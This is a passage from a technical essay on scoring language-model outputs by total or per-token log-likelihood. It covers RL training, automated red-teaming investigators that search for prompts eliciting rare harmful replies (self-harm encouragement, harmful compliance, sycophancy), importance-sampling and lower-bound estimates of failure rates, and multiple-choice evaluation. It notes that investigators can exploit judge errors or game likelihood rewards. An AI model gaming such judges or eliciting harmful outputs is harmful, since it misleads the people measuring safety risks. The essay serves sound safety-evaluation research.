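| Model and dataset | Before training | Total | Mean | Probability | Arithmetic mean | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | −1.287 | −1.112 | −1.118 | −1.286 | −1.116 | −1.113 |
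| Qwen, NuminaProof | −1.184 | −1.017 | −1.024 | −1.186 | −1.022 | −1.017 |
| Llama, Alpaca | −1.349 | −0.940 | −0.945 | −1.577 | −0.951 | −0.938 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | −1.397 | −0.890 | −0.893 | −1.298 | −0.899 | −0.891 |

The total and the mean nearly tie again. The total is ahead by 0.006 or less in all four rows, even though the measure itself is a mean. The plain probability had no effect on proofs, made Llama worse on Alpaca and helped Qwen only a little.

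The proof partly explains this by showing that, for any one question, the total and the mean rank all possible reasoning identically. Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtract a group average from each reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the total still gives more weight to questions with long answers. The experiment in effect tests that weighting, which turned out to matter very little.

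The plain probability also ranks the reasoning identically, so its failure shows that a correct ranking isn't enough when learning depends on the size of the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the tiny differences between the probabilities of long answers, but it wouldn't recover the information in the log-probabilities. If four attempts have total log-probabilities of −250, −255, −260 and −265, the first is about 150 times as probable as the second. The first would get an advantage of 1.7, and the other three would get nearly identical advantages of about −0.6 despite their different totals.

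### How far this carries over to elicitation

The near tie probably carries over to ranking prompts for a single string, which is the case the proof covers. The failure of the plain probability should carry over too, and may be worse, because the strings that safety researchers look for are often very improbable at the start.

The success of the log-likelihood rewards on long answers is weaker evidence. In this experiment the same model writes the reasoning and scores the answer, so each update makes good reasoning more probable and also directly raises the probability of the reference answer. The second effect is ordinary fine-tuning, which can't help an investigator because the target model stays frozen.

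The second effect seems to explain nearly all of the results on long answers. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9 whether the reward was the total or the mean log-likelihood, and the final scores were almost the same as those from fine-tuning without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues could use penalties to keep the reasoning longer, but the scores got worse. So the experiment doesn't show that a log-likelihood reward for a long text can teach a model to write something useful before it. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence that it can, because their target model never changed.

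The comparison also provides little evidence about how the reward balances against fluency and diversity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a penalty with a weight of only 0.001 for short answers and none in their main runs on long ones. Switching from the total to the mean while keeping a strong penalty could make a much larger difference than they saw.

### The tokens of the prompt

Researchers must also combine token probabilities when they train the investigator, because training raises or lowers the probability of its prompts, and each prompt is a sequence of tokens. The proof doesn't apply here, since prompts for the same string differ in length. None of the studies below trained an investigator, so applying their findings to its prompts is an inference.

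For a winning prompt x₊ and a losing prompt x₋, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β × [r(x₊) − r(x₋)])

Here r(x) is how much the total log-probability of x has risen since the start of training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty for change. Li and colleagues use this form. Because r is a total, tiny increases per token can add up to a large rise in a long prompt. For example, a rise of 1.28 requires an average increase of 0.01 per token in a 128-token prompt, compared with 0.08 in a 16-token prompt.

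Grinsztajn and colleagues divide r(x) by the number of tokens in x. They trained Llama 2 7B to summarize Reddit posts using DPO and a related method, with and without this averaging, and scored the summaries with a separate reward model. The best β in their appendix was 30 times as large with averaging, as one would expect from dividing r by the length of a summary (about 35 to 70 tokens). For most of the training, averaging gave higher scores for summaries of the same length. Later, the models trained with averaging wrote longer summaries than the others and more often ended them in endless punctuation. An investigator trained this way might find better prompts of a given length at first, but researchers should watch for padding and keep a limit on length.

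SimPO, another preference method, also averages over tokens, but it drops the comparison with the model at the start of training. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives a reason for such averaging, while warning that the derivation is informal and works backwards from the answer. Many preference datasets rely on a language model to pick the better reply, and such models tend to favor long replies. If their preference grows in proportion to length, dividing by length cancels it. This reason doesn't apply to a fixed string, because the score there is the string's likelihood and doesn't involve a judge that favors long prompts.

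In reinforcement learning, the update that increases the expected reward is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the prompt's total log-probability. GRPO divides this by the prompt's length, so if a 10-token prompt and a 100-token prompt both have an advantage of 1, each token of the short one is weighted ten times as heavily. GRPO therefore favors short prompts among those with positive advantages, but it also penalizes long prompts less per token when advantages are negative, so bad prompts tend to get longer.

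Liu and colleagues found this bias in GRPO and in five popular open-source programs for an older method, PPO, even though PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. When they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, its answers kept getting longer after the improvement in reward had slowed. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the length and drops the standard deviation. It stopped this continued growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. *RL in Name Only* (2025) also traces much of the extra length to training on incorrect answers. The effect on accuracy is less clear. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones, removing the bias didn't change the performance trends.

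An investigator trained with GRPO would probably write short prompts where it succeeds and long, rambling ones where it fails. Dropping the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would also mean that the string's total and mean likelihood scores are no longer exactly equivalent as rewards, so researchers who adopt the correction have to choose between them again.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean at another point, when correcting for outdated samples. Researchers often sample a large batch of text and then update the model several times, so the later updates use text from a slightly outdated model. The usual correction is to weight each text by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. GRPO does this for each token separately, which Zheng and colleagues blame for unstable training. Their method, GSPO, developed by Alibaba's Qwen team,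 uses one ratio for the whole text. It raises that ratio to the power 1/T, where T is now the length of the text in training, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. If this mean moves too far from 1, GSPO ignores the text for that update.

Without the exponent, changes in a few tokens could make the ratio vary widely, and texts of different lengths would need different limits. But *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the averaged ratio is no longer an exact correction. *ReSPO* (2026) adds that the correction weakens as the text gets longer, much as the mean weakens the reward in the optimum above. An averaged ratio of 1.01 means a 10-token text has become 1.1 times as probable, or a 1,000-token text about 21,000 times as probable.

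In GSPO, Zheng and colleagues stop rewarding a good text once its averaged ratio passes 1.0004. This limit lets the probability of a 1,000-token answer rise by 49% per batch, but that of a 64-token prompt by only 2.6%. An investigator using GSPO with short prompts would probably need wider limits.

GSPO also keeps GRPO's division by length in its updates. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the same vision-language model with both methods, and its answers got longer with GRPO but shorter with GSPO. They attribute this to GSPO's limits, which discard more of the bad answers, so the push toward short good answers outweighs the push from bad ones. In GRPO, the two roughly balance. They multiply each text's loss by its length so that every token again has equal weight. On one mathematics competition, this raised accuracy over GSPO by up to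 2.9% for one model and 6.9% for another. Under plain GSPO, an investigator's prompts would probably get shorter, perhaps until they lost the context that makes a string likely.

The reward alone can also change the length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the training data, GSPO's answers grew instead of shrinking. In elicitation, a longer prompt has more room to set up a context or repeat the string, so an unbiased method may still produce longer prompts. Researchers can check for this before training by sampling many prompts for each string and correlating prompt length with the score separately for each string. Pooling the strings can give a misleading correlation. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' proof dataset, the correlation between the length of Llama's reasoning and the log-probability of the answer was slightly positive across all questions but clearly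 negative within individual questions, and the reasoning collapsed early in training.

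## Scoring a behavior that can be worded in many ways

The total and the mean rank prompts identically only when researchers score every prompt on the same string. Most behaviors that worry developers can't be captured by one string. For example, a chatbot can tell a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine in thousands of ways, and different prompts bring out different ones. Because the length of the reply varies with the prompt, the total and the mean can favor different prompts, and both can favor a prompt that rarely produces the behavior.

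### Why the ranking guarantee fails

Suppose an investigator scores each prompt by the likelihood of the highest-scoring reply that gives the bad advice. The table compares three hypothetical prompts.

| Prompt | Behavior rate | Typical replies showing the behavior | Tokens | Best total | Best mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10,000 equally likely wordings | 40 | −10.4 | −0.26 |
| B | 1% | One stock phrase | 4 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
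| C | 0.01% | Long, predictable lists | 400 | −29.2 | −0.07 |

The total ranks B highest because all of B's probability is on a single short phrase. The mean ranks C highest because 400 easily predicted tokens outweigh the unlikely start of the list, which the model produces only once in 10,000 replies. Prompt A works 30 times as often as B and 3,000 times as often as C, but it ranks first under neither score because each of its many wordings gets only a small share of the 30%.

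To elicit a behavior defined by a description, Li and colleagues first pick a reply that fits the description and then look for a prompt that elicits that reply. The target is then a fixed string again, so the guarantee holds, but the outcome depends on which reply they pick. If they picked prompt B's stock phrase, prompt A could get a very low score even though it is the best of the three prompts.

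### Rubrics and judges

To avoid scoring the wording, researchers can have a judge model apply a rubric, a written description of what counts as the behavior, to each reply. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a general setup in which an evaluator scores the reply on each criterion in the rubric, and a rule combines these scores into one reward. The evaluator can be a language model, a program or a trained reward model. With a yes-or-no rubric, let h(y) be 1 if reply y counts as the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The behavior rate is the average of h over replies sampled from the target model. This score doesn't include a reply's length or likelihood.

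Scoring replies with a judge still requires choosing a cutoff. Angell and colleagues use a judge that gives each reply one of five harm scores from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. For sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, they require a reply to score at least 50 out of 100 on both sycophancy and coherence. The coherence requirement excludes gibberish.

Judges also make mistakes, and training can exploit them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubric scores made two models' answers to health questions much less appropriate by a separate measure, which fell from 54.1 to 26.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 62.5 to 29.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. An investigator trained on a judge's scores might find prompts whose replies the judge wrongly accepts. Even a very accurate judge can mislead when the behavior is rare. If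 it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a one-in-a-million behavior will look about 100 times as common as it is.

The bigger difficulty for an investigator is that the judge almost always answers no. If the investigator samples 16 replies to each prompt, a prompt with a behavior rate of one in 10,000 has a 0.16% chance of producing any success, and one with a rate of one in a million has a 0.0016% chance. Both nearly always get a reward of zero, so the investigator can't learn that the first is 100 times better. Measuring a low rate accurately takes even more sampling. For a rate of one in 100,000, getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate requires about 10 million replies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, call the sampling needed to estimate such rare failures prohibitive.

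### A lower bound from a proposal model

Likelihoods can provide the missing signal if researchers add a proposal model, a second model that shows the behavior more often than the target does. Suppose for now that every reply from the proposal model q shows the behavior, and let B be the set of all replies that do. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The behavior rate is the sum of p(y | x) over every reply y in B.
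2. Keep only the replies that q can write, which can't increase the sum, and multiply and divide each term by q(y). The result is an average over replies drawn from q, so p(B | x) ≥ E[p(y | x) ÷ q(y)].
3. Take logarithms. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

log p(B | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) − log q(y)]

Both terms on the right are total log-likelihoods. To estimate the bound, a researcher samples replies from q, computes each reply's total under the target model, subtracts its total under q, and averages the differences.

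Subtracting log q corrects for the number of wordings. For prompt A, a proposal that assigns equal probability to all 10,000 wordings gives each a log-probability of −9.2. Subtracting this from −10.4 gives −1.2, the log of 30%. For prompt B, a proposal that always produces the stock phrase gives it a log-probability of zero, so the bound is −4.6, the log of 1%. With a well-matched proposal for each prompt, the bound ranks all three prompts correctly.

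Splitting the total into behavior and wording, as before, shows that the bound falls below the log of the behavior rate by exactly the KL divergence from q to p(y | x, B), the target's distribution over replies that show the behavior. The bound equals the log of the behavior rate only when q uses each wording as often as the target does when it shows the behavior. For example, if a target model shows a behavior in 0.1% of replies, using one wording in 0.09% and another in 0.01%, q must use the first wording 90% of the time and the second 10%.

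| Proposal model | Bound | Implied behavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always the second wording | −9.21 | 0.01% |
| Half and half | −7.42 | 0.06% |
| Always the first wording | −7.01 | 0.09% |
| First wording 90% of the time, second 10% | −6.91 | 0.10% |

When q always writes the same reply, the bound is that reply's total log-likelihood. A low value therefore doesn't show that a behavior is rare. The proposal may word it differently from the target.

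The bound is guaranteed only if q always shows the behavior. If q were the target model itself, the two totals would cancel and the "bound" would be zero, implying a rate of 100%. If a proposal sometimes fails to show the behavior, researchers can discard the replies that the judge rejects and add the log of the share it accepts to the bound. If the judge accepts half of the replies, this lowers the bound by 0.69.

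### Why the bound is a smoother reward

With perfectly matched proposals, a single reply gives a bound of −9.2 for the earlier prompt with a behavior rate of one in 10,000 and −13.8 for the one with a rate of one in a million. If a small change to a prompt makes every harmful wording twice as likely, the bound rises by 0.69, even though the investigator could sample thousands of ordinary replies without noticing a difference.

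If researchers use the same q for every prompt, log q doesn't depend on the prompt. The bound then ranks prompts by the average total log-likelihood of q's replies, so the reward is a fixed-string reward averaged over many strings. Because these strings differ in length, total and per-token scores may no longer rank prompts the same way. Suppose q writes one reply of 10 tokens and another of 100, equally often. Compared with prompt E, prompt D raises the short reply's total by 2 and lowers the long reply's total by 4. The average total is 1 lower under D, so E ranks higher. Per token, the changes are +0.2 and −0.04, so the average is 0.08 higher under D, and D ranks higher.

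An investigator can also raise the bound without making the behavior more common, by making the target model's wording more like the proposal's. Suppose a new prompt leaves the behavior rate in the table above at 0.1% but makes the two wordings equally likely. The half-and-half proposal's bound rises from −7.42 to −6.91, which rewards the investigator for changing only the wording. Researchers can limit this effect by refitting the proposal as the prompts change.

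### Dividing the bound by length

The difference between the two models' scores is no longer a bound if researchers average over tokens. For example, a behavior might be defined as starting with reply L's improbable first token, which has a log-probability of −6.0. A well-matched proposal always writes that token and then continues as the target would. The remaining 49 tokens have the same probabilities under both models and cancel, so the difference between the totals is −6.0. This bound is tight and gives the correct behavior rate of 0.25%.

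Dividing the log of the rate by 50 tokens gives −0.12, which would imply a rate of 89%. For 500-token replies that start the same way, the implied rate would be 98.8%. The log of a rate is never above zero, so dividing it by the length always moves it toward zero and makes the behavior look more common.

If every reply has the same length, multiplying the average per-token value by that length recovers the bound. If lengths vary, the average per-token value isn't enough to recover it. Suppose a 10-token reply and a 100-token reply both have a total difference of −6.0. Their per-token differences are −0.6 and −0.06, which average −0.33. Multiplying this by the average length of 55 gives −18.2 instead of −6.0.

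### Transluce's propensity bound

The nonprofit lab Transluce introduced a bound of this type, the propensity bound (PRBO), in June 2025. Chowdhury, one of its developers, described it as a variational lower bound on the probability that a model exhibits a target behavior. "Variational" means that the bound holds for any proposal model, so researchers can tighten it by finding a better one.

According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound covers both how often and how much a model's replies satisfy a description. If a judge gives each reply a score s(y) between 0 and 1, the same derivation shows that the log of the target model's average score is at least E[log s(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y)], as long as every reply sampled from q scores above zero.

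Transluce used the bound to guide investigators trained by reinforcement learning against Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann says the lab turned to a proposal model because the reward for such rare behaviors was too sparse. She also cautions that finding these situations doesn't show how likely they are in real use.

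The talk and the summary describe the bound only in words, and neither mentions dividing by length. A reader would need to know whether a reported PRBO value was divided by length before converting it into a rate, because a per-token value could make a very rare behavior look common.

### Importance sampling

The bound averages the logs of the ratios between p and q. Averaging the ratios themselves gives the behavior rate exactly, a method called importance sampling:

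p(B | x) = E[h(y) × w(y)], where w(y) = p(y | x) ÷ q(y | x)

The average is again over replies drawn from q, which may depend on the prompt. The weight w(y) = exp(total under the target − total under q) corrects for how much more or less often q produces y than the target does. Not every reply from q has to show the behavior, because h(y) is zero for those that don't. But q must be able to produce every harmful reply that the target might produce, or the estimate will leave some out.

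Suppose researchers sample 500 replies from q, and the judge finds 200 of them harmful. If those 200 have an average weight of 0.00025, the estimated behavior rate is 200 × 0.00025 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If they sampled 500 replies from the target model instead, they would have a 5% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

With the half-and-half proposal from the earlier table, the two wordings get weights of 0.0018 and 0.0002. These average 0.001, which is exactly the behavior rate, while the bound implied only 0.0006. The proposal that makes the bound tight is also ideal for importance sampling, because every reply would have the same weight, equal to the behavior rate, and one sample would be enough. Angell and colleagues note that sampling from this proposal is generally infeasible.

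### Why long replies make the weights unstable

The log of a weight is the sum, over all tokens in the reply, of the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the two models. If these differences vary independently with the same standard deviation, the variance of the log-weight grows in proportion to the reply's length. For example, if that standard deviation is 0.1, the log-weight has a standard deviation of 1 for a 100-token reply and 3.2 for a 1,000-token reply.

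The variance of the weights themselves grows much faster. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO* that it grows exponentially with length, because a weight is a product of token ratios. In this example, if the log-weights follow a bell curve, estimating the average weight with a standard error of 10% would take about 170 samples for 100-token replies and about 2.2 million for 1,000-token replies. With fewer samples, most estimates are too low, because much of the average comes from a few huge weights that rarely turn up.

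The lower bound is much more stable because it averages logs. With only 100 replies of 1,000 tokens each, its standard error would be about 0.32 nats. But it would converge to a value 5 nats too low, which understates the behavior rate by a factor of about 150. A stable underestimate can still be more useful to an investigator comparing prompts than an estimate that is right on average but varies widely between batches.

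Dividing the log-weight by length, as GSPO does, also makes the weights more stable, but they no longer estimate the behavior rate. For the behavior that begins with L's first token, the well-matched proposal's true weight of 0.0025 becomes 0.89. Sampling more replies would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

GSPO is designed to keep training updates stable, so some bias may be acceptable. Shen and colleagues instead keep the total weight and smoothly reduce the influence of extreme values. In their tests on mathematics problems, this raised the average accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 70.0%, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative, GSPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it tied with the best alternative. Reducing extreme weights also introduces bias, so the method is suited to training a model but not to measuring how often a behavior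 occurs.

### Harmful replies that appear only with repeated sampling

Angell and colleagues used unnormalized weights to measure how often five safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. They started with ordinary sampling. For each of 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test, they generated one reply greedily and sampled 10,000 more. The requests included no tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

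| Model | Greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful replies to more.

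False alarms could inflate the last column, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests by mistake. But only 17.9% of Olmo's requests were marked, so if the judge makes false alarms at the same rate on every model, that rate can't be much above one in 50,000. False alarms would then explain at most about 18 points of any model's figure.

For importance sampling, the researchers made less safe versions of each target model by changing the model's internal activity while it wrote, without retraining it. They chose the version they expected to give the most stable estimates. A more strongly altered model produces more harmful replies, but its token probabilities also differ more from the target's, so the importance weights vary more.

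Estimates from 1,000 proposal samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling overall. They also tested it on sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviors.

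The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples included no harmful reply, so it provides good evidence for rates down to about one in 10,000, but not for much lower ones. Some of the reported estimates are far lower, such as Phi-4's estimated rate of 5 harmful replies in a trillion for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Direct sampling can't check such a number, and it might be this low only because the proposal worded its harmful replies in ways that Phi-4 almost never would.

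A rewording of that question with the same meaning had an estimated rate of 0.15%. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 such rewordings of each of 309 requests, and many of the estimates shifted by several orders of magnitude. A rate measured for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when users ask for the same thing in their own words. Sampling from the model on the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner, so the method can identify which wordings are riskier.

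The method requires access to a model's internals. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn conversations with models that answer without reasoning first. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the reasoning tokens, even if the judge reads only the final answer. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the variance problem would probably get much worse unless the proposal stayed very close to the target.

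### Rare outputs across many prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often randomly drawn prompts make a particular token the model's top choice. The model always writes its top choice, so only the prompt is random. The importance weights therefore compare the probabilities of prompts instead of replies, and they are also products over all the prompt's tokens.

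They tested three small models, with one to four layers, on eight kinds of random prompts, such as strings of English words or computer code. For each combination of model and prompt type, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested whether each method could estimate those probabilities using only 65,536 runs.

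Importance sampling did best overall, but it requires finding prompts that produce the token. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, which could in principle work even when nobody can find such a prompt. One version assumes that each recorded activity pattern can be split into two independent parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial samples. This version was less accurate than importance sampling but better than counting.

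Each estimate was scored with the formula r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while an estimate ten times too high gets 1.4. This asymmetry seems sensible for safety work, where underestimating a risk is usually the worse mistake.

Later work extends both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activity for the region that produces the rare behavior and estimates that region's total probability, since finding one failure doesn't show how likely failures are. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead considers randomness in the model's replies. Angell and colleagues describe its method as a step-by-step random search that favors replies with high judge scores. The paper's experiments measured the readability of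 children's stories rather than harmful behavior.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues try to predict the worst failures among many future prompts from a much smaller test. They measure the behavior rate p for each test prompt, take the ten highest rates, and extrapolate using a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Under this pattern, −log p for the most dangerous prompts should shrink by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

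Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a log-probability of −20, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has −14. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the log-probability by 0.7. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of −9.8 for 10,000 prompts and −6.9 for 100,000. The worst prompt in a deployment with 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behavior about once in 1,000 samples, even though a developer testing 100 prompts would probably see no failures.

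If the log-probabilities all belong to a single fixed string, this extrapolation works equally well with the per-token mean. Dividing every value by the string's length doesn't change the factor of 0.7, so multiplying the forecast by the length gives the same answer as using totals. A developer still needs the total to convert the forecast into a rate or to calculate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment.

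The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst case 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. On average they were off by a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

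Most of these tests used the likelihood of a specific sentence, or of a key word within it. Scoring only the key word gives higher probabilities, but it applies only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. The results therefore mostly support forecasting the likelihood of chosen text. Angell and colleagues think their method could provide estimates of the behavior itself for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. In a similar test, they used estimates from 30% of their rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were fairly accurate.

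*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) finds that the forecasting formula usually overestimates risk, which is the safer direction. But the formula can underestimate risk when a rare, especially dangerous type of prompt appears in deployment but not in the test.

### Extrapolating from counted failures

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request without using reply likelihoods. They blend the target model with a less safe version of it, combining the two models' next-token scores at each step, and count how often the blend complies. In their tests, once this rate was below about 50%, its log fell roughly in a straight line as the target's share of the blend increased. Extending the line to a share of 100% gives an estimate for the target model alone.

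For example, suppose the blended model complies in 30 of 100 replies when the target's share is 60%, and in 3 of 100 when it is 70%. The rate falls tenfold for each 10-point increase in the target's share, so extending the line gives 0.003% for the target alone. The method counts outcomes, so it has no weights that become unstable as replies get longer. But extrapolation magnifies counting errors. If the second count had been 1 instead of 3, the prediction would have been 0.00004%, and if it had been 6, 0.05%. Using more points along the line reduces this problem.

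Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. They measured how well the estimates separated requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never accepted. The method matched direct counting with up to 30 times fewer replies and did better than importance sampling. However, this test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate the estimated rates are. The comparison may also underestimate importance sampling, because they sampled directly from the less safe model, while Angell and colleagues first looked for a proposal distribution that kept the variance low.

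A reader of their post gave an example where the extrapolation would fail. Suppose a target model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version often uses "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Blending in more of the less safe model makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extrapolated insult rate would be about one in a million, which is 11 times too low. Importance sampling with that proposal would usually give the same wrong answer, because a "buffoon" reply would have a very large weight but hardly ever appear in the sample. If the proposal never produced "buffoon", the lower bound would be at most about one in a million, but it would still be valid.

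## Tests that compare the likelihood of fixed answers

Sampling enough replies to catch a rare behavior takes a lot of compute, and a judge then has to assess them. Researchers can use less compute by testing the model without generating any text. They write a question and a few possible answers, score each answer using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, and count the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Such tests are used to measure knowledge, truthfulness, stereotypes and dispositions. The result depends heavily on how the token probabilities are combined, and it can differ from what the model writes when it generates its own answer.

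### Four ways to score an answer

The model reads the question followed by one answer and computes a probability for each of the answer's tokens. Researchers repeat this for every answer. EleutherAI describes four rules for turning these probabilities into a score for an answer a to a question x:

- No normalization: log p(a | x)
- Per token: log p(a | x) ÷ number of tokens in a
- Per byte: log p(a | x) ÷ number of bytes in a
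- Relative to no question: log p(a | x) − log p(a)

In the last rule, p(a) is the probability of the answer when the model hasn't seen the question. The difference, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

The table applies the rules to the question "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?", using hypothetical log-probabilities.

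| Answer | Tokens | Bytes | Total | Without the question | Per token | Per byte | Relative to no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It dissolves | 2 | 12 | −3.0 | −9.0 | −1.50 | −0.250 | 6.0 |
| It stays in your stomach for seven years | 8 | 40 | −8.0 | −21.0 | −1.00 | −0.200 | 13.0 |
| It passes through the digestive system intact | 7 | 45 | −8.4 | −22.0 | −1.20 | −0.187 | 13.6 |
| Intestinal obstruction | 5 | 22 | −14.0 | −30.0 | −2.80 | −0.636 | 16.0 |

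Each rule picks a different answer. The total picks the shortest, the per-token score the popular myth, the per-byte score the correct answer, and the last rule a rare medical phrase. The four answers have a combined probability of only about 5%, so this model would begin about 95% of its replies differently.

OpenAI used the per-token score for most of its tests of GPT-3 in 2020. It used the last rule for three tests, and EleutherAI notes that the only reason OpenAI gave was better performance. EleutherAI's testing program, lm-evaluation-harness, reports the unnormalized result as "acc" and a length-normalized one as "acc_norm". EleutherAI describes acc_norm as dividing by bytes, but the current code, reproduced on the lm-evaluation-harness *Metrics* page, divides by characters. A separate "acc_bytes" divides by bytes. The two methods give the same result for plain English, but can differ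 when answers mix alphabets, since a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes.

### Tokenizers and length

The program has no per-token accuracy metric because EleutherAI wants scores that don't depend on the tokenizer. Suppose two models both give answer A a total of −6 and answer B a total of −8. The first model's tokenizer splits A into three tokens and B into five, so the per-token means are −2.0 and −1.6, and B scores higher. The second model's tokenizer splits each answer into four tokens, so the means are −1.5 and −2.0, and A scores higher. A has the higher total for both models. The same answer also has the higher per-byte score for both models, but which answer that is depends on their lengths in bytes.

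Some recent tests still average over tokens. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a test of medical knowledge, picks the answer with the highest geometric mean token probability. Averaging over tokens matters most when researchers compare models from different developers, because those models usually have different tokenizers.

Dividing by length can also overcorrect. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* reports that normalization frequently replaces the bias toward short answers with one toward long answers. For example, suppose every answer starts with a log-probability of −4 and each token typically lowers it by 0.5. A typical 8-token answer then has a total of −8 and a mean of −1.0, and a typical 16-token answer has a total of −12 and a mean of −0.75. The total favors the short answer and the mean favors the long one, although neither is more probable than usual for its length. The paper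 proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which uses an explicit assumption about how answer lengths vary to remove this kind of linear relationship between length and total log-probability. It showed less length bias than either the total or the mean and needs no extra computation by the language model.

Other results suggest that no scoring rule is best everywhere. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, length normalization unexpectedly lowered most models' accuracy on tasks whose answers varied slightly in length. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), which tested small models, dividing scores by the number of characters often worked better than dividing by the number of tokens on two common-sense tests, but some models did better with tokens.

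*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring rules by how useful they are to developers during training, which meant that scores should rise steadily as training continues, stand clearly above chance, and rank models consistently. In tests of 26 models with 2 billion parameters, dividing by characters did better than other rules in only 55% of comparisons. PMI scores stood most clearly above chance for these models but rose least steadily. With models of 7 billion parameters or more, PMI was no longer the best at separating models from chance.

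Two reasonable ways of testing the same six Norwegian models ranked them largely in reverse order, with the top model under one coming last under the other. The two set-ups differed in five ways, including normalization, so the scoring rule alone may not explain the reversal.

### When synonyms compete

Apart from length, a good answer can also lose because different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is named after this problem and illustrates it with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model that can answer the question correctly will give much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving less for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above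 "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

Their remedy is a version of PMI. Models estimate an answer's probability poorly without context, so Holtzman and colleagues replace the question with a short generic phrase such as "the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is improbable after that phrase too, so subtracting its log-probability after the phrase from its log-probability after the question corrects for the rare wording.

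They compared the rules on 16 sets of questions. With the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the sets. The table shows this model's accuracy on four of them.

| Test | Total | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
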